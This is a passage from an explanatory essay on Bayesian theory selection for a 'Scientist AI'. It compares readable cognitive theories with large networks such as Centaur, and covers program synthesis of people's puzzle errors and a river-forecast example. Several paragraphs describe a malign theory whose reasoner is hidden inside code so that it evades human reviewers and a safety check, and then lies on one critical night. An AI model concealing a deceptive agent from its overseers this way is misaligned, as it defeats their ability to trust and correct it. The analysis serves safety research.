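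Kwon and colleagues found that readable programs need checking too. A program can score well by using the choice it is meant to predict, or later rewards, and this can be hard to notice in code. In Python, position −1 in a list means the last item, so a program that looks up "the previous trial" on the first trial may get the final one. DisCo bans such lookups. It also scrambles the future data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change.

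The largest comparison involves Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues first presented in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2025. They trained an existing language model further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen better than existing cognitive models did. If the advantage were only 0.05 bits per choice, the readable theories would be 500,000 bits behind after 10 million choices. But Centaur has 70 billion parameters, or about a trillion bits at 16 bits each, so a prior that favours short theories would still prefer the cognitive models unless the network made up for its length by also predicting a great deal of other data. Such a prior can therefore protect readable theories from a very large network that predicts better, but it offers much less protection against a short program with an agent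 inside.

But existing cognitive models may not be the best readable theories. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for readable explanations of people's mistakes on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model one person's wrong answer and a program for the correct rule, and the model proposed small edits to the program. A computer ran each edited program and kept those that produced the same wrong answer.

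This worked for 3,636 of 7,402 wrong answers (49.1%). Many of the programs were simplifications. In one puzzle, the solver had to find which of eight rotations and reflections fitted the surrounding pattern, and some people's answers matched a program that always used the same one.

The language model saw each answer before writing the program, so the 49.1% figure doesn't measure prediction. The method also allowed only a few edits, so readable programs may be able to explain more than this figure suggests. For half of the wrong answers that the method could explain, at least two different programs fitted, which means a readable program can reproduce what someone did without being the rule they followed.

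### When the true theory is missing

A theory that predicts slightly worse than its rival loses weight as observations accumulate. Suppose the best readable theory without an agent predicts the river gauge 0.05 bits worse per reading than a theory with an agent. This would happen if the theory with the agent gave the actual reading twice the probability on one reading in 20 and the two theories agreed on the rest. After 10,000 readings, the odds for the theory with the agent have grown by a factor of 2^500, so it is ahead if it is less than 500 bits longer. A gauge that reports every 15 minutes produces that many readings in about three and a half months, so even a special 500-bit penalty on every theory with an agent would offset this advantage only for that long.

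If theory B wins, with its sluice operator, that is a good outcome because the system has learned something true about the river. The danger is a guard that removes B and leaves theory C. If reviewers reject every theory in which they can find a planner, they will reject B because its operator is easy to see, but miss the reasoner in C because it is inside a program.

While B was a candidate, C's extra ten bits of length kept its weight near one in a thousand. Without B, C's main competitor is theory A, which models only rain. Say B is 100 bits longer than A, which makes C 110 bits longer than A. If A predicts 0.05 bits worse per reading, C is 390 bits ahead after 10,000 readings and has practically all the weight. A version of B with the operator hidden in code might also get past the reviewers and keep C's weight low, but they could hardly count on that. An honest theory about agents is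 the best protection against a malign one, because no other kind of theory predicts as well as the malign one does.

A language that excluded every planner, including those in code, would also exclude C. The town would then get poor forecasts and might not realise how poor they were. Suppose two theories are both wrong, but one predicts 0.01 bits better per reading than the other. After 10,000 readings it is 100 bits ahead and has almost all the weight in the mixture. Posterior weights depend only on how theories compare with one another, so a false theory can get nearly all the weight. Bengio and colleagues define honesty as reporting the posterior, so they accept that an honest Predictor can be mistaken in this way. The safety check uses the same posterior, so the error would affect it too.

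Murphy measured the accuracy lost when the true law is missing from the candidates. One version of the chemistry system could use only nine standard laws, while another could ask the language model for more. In the nine reactions that followed a standard law, both versions passed every time. In the other 48, the restricted version's pass rate after 15 measurements was 39.6 percentage points lower, and its typical squared error was about 28 times as large.

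Murphy's system can detect that something is missing because it compares its best law with the data as well as with other laws. A similar check would help the Scientist AI, but it would have to be stricter, because Murphy's uses the median error, which can hide a rare but important failure. A river theory that was wrong only on stormy nights would pass, and so would Theory C, whose record is excellent until the night it lies. When the best law fails the check, the system considers theories that weren't on its list. For a river with a sluice gate, one of the first would probably include somebody operating the gate.

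### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The physicist in the 2025 paper judges a stream by intuition and can't explain all of these judgements, but can still write down the equations behind them. A readable theory loses no predictive power in this case, because the intuition is only a fast way of calculating what the theory implies.

Other skills have no known equations behind them. Suppose the sluice operator can tell from the sound of the water that the river is about to rise, but can't describe what to listen for. A readable theory can include the statement "the water sounds as it does before a flood", but it also needs a way to determine from a recording whether that statement is true. A table covering every possible recording would be far too large. If nobody can write a short rule, the theory has to include a trained network or leave the skill out.

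The Predictor can't make up for the omission. It is a neural network and could learn to recognise the sound, but it is trained to match the posterior. If no theory connects the sound with floods, the posterior doesn't either, so training the Predictor to match it more closely would remove that skill and make the forecast worse. To keep the skill, the designers have to turn to the paper's "last resort" of allowing theories that contain networks nobody can read.

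The system can also use what the operator knows by asking. It can record "the operator said at noon that the river would rise" as a communication act and learn from past records how often such warnings come true. This theory is fully readable, and it lets the town benefit from the operator's skill even though nobody can explain that skill. But the theory has to account for whether the operator is attentive, mistaken or lying to protect the mill, so a ban on theories about agents would rule it out.
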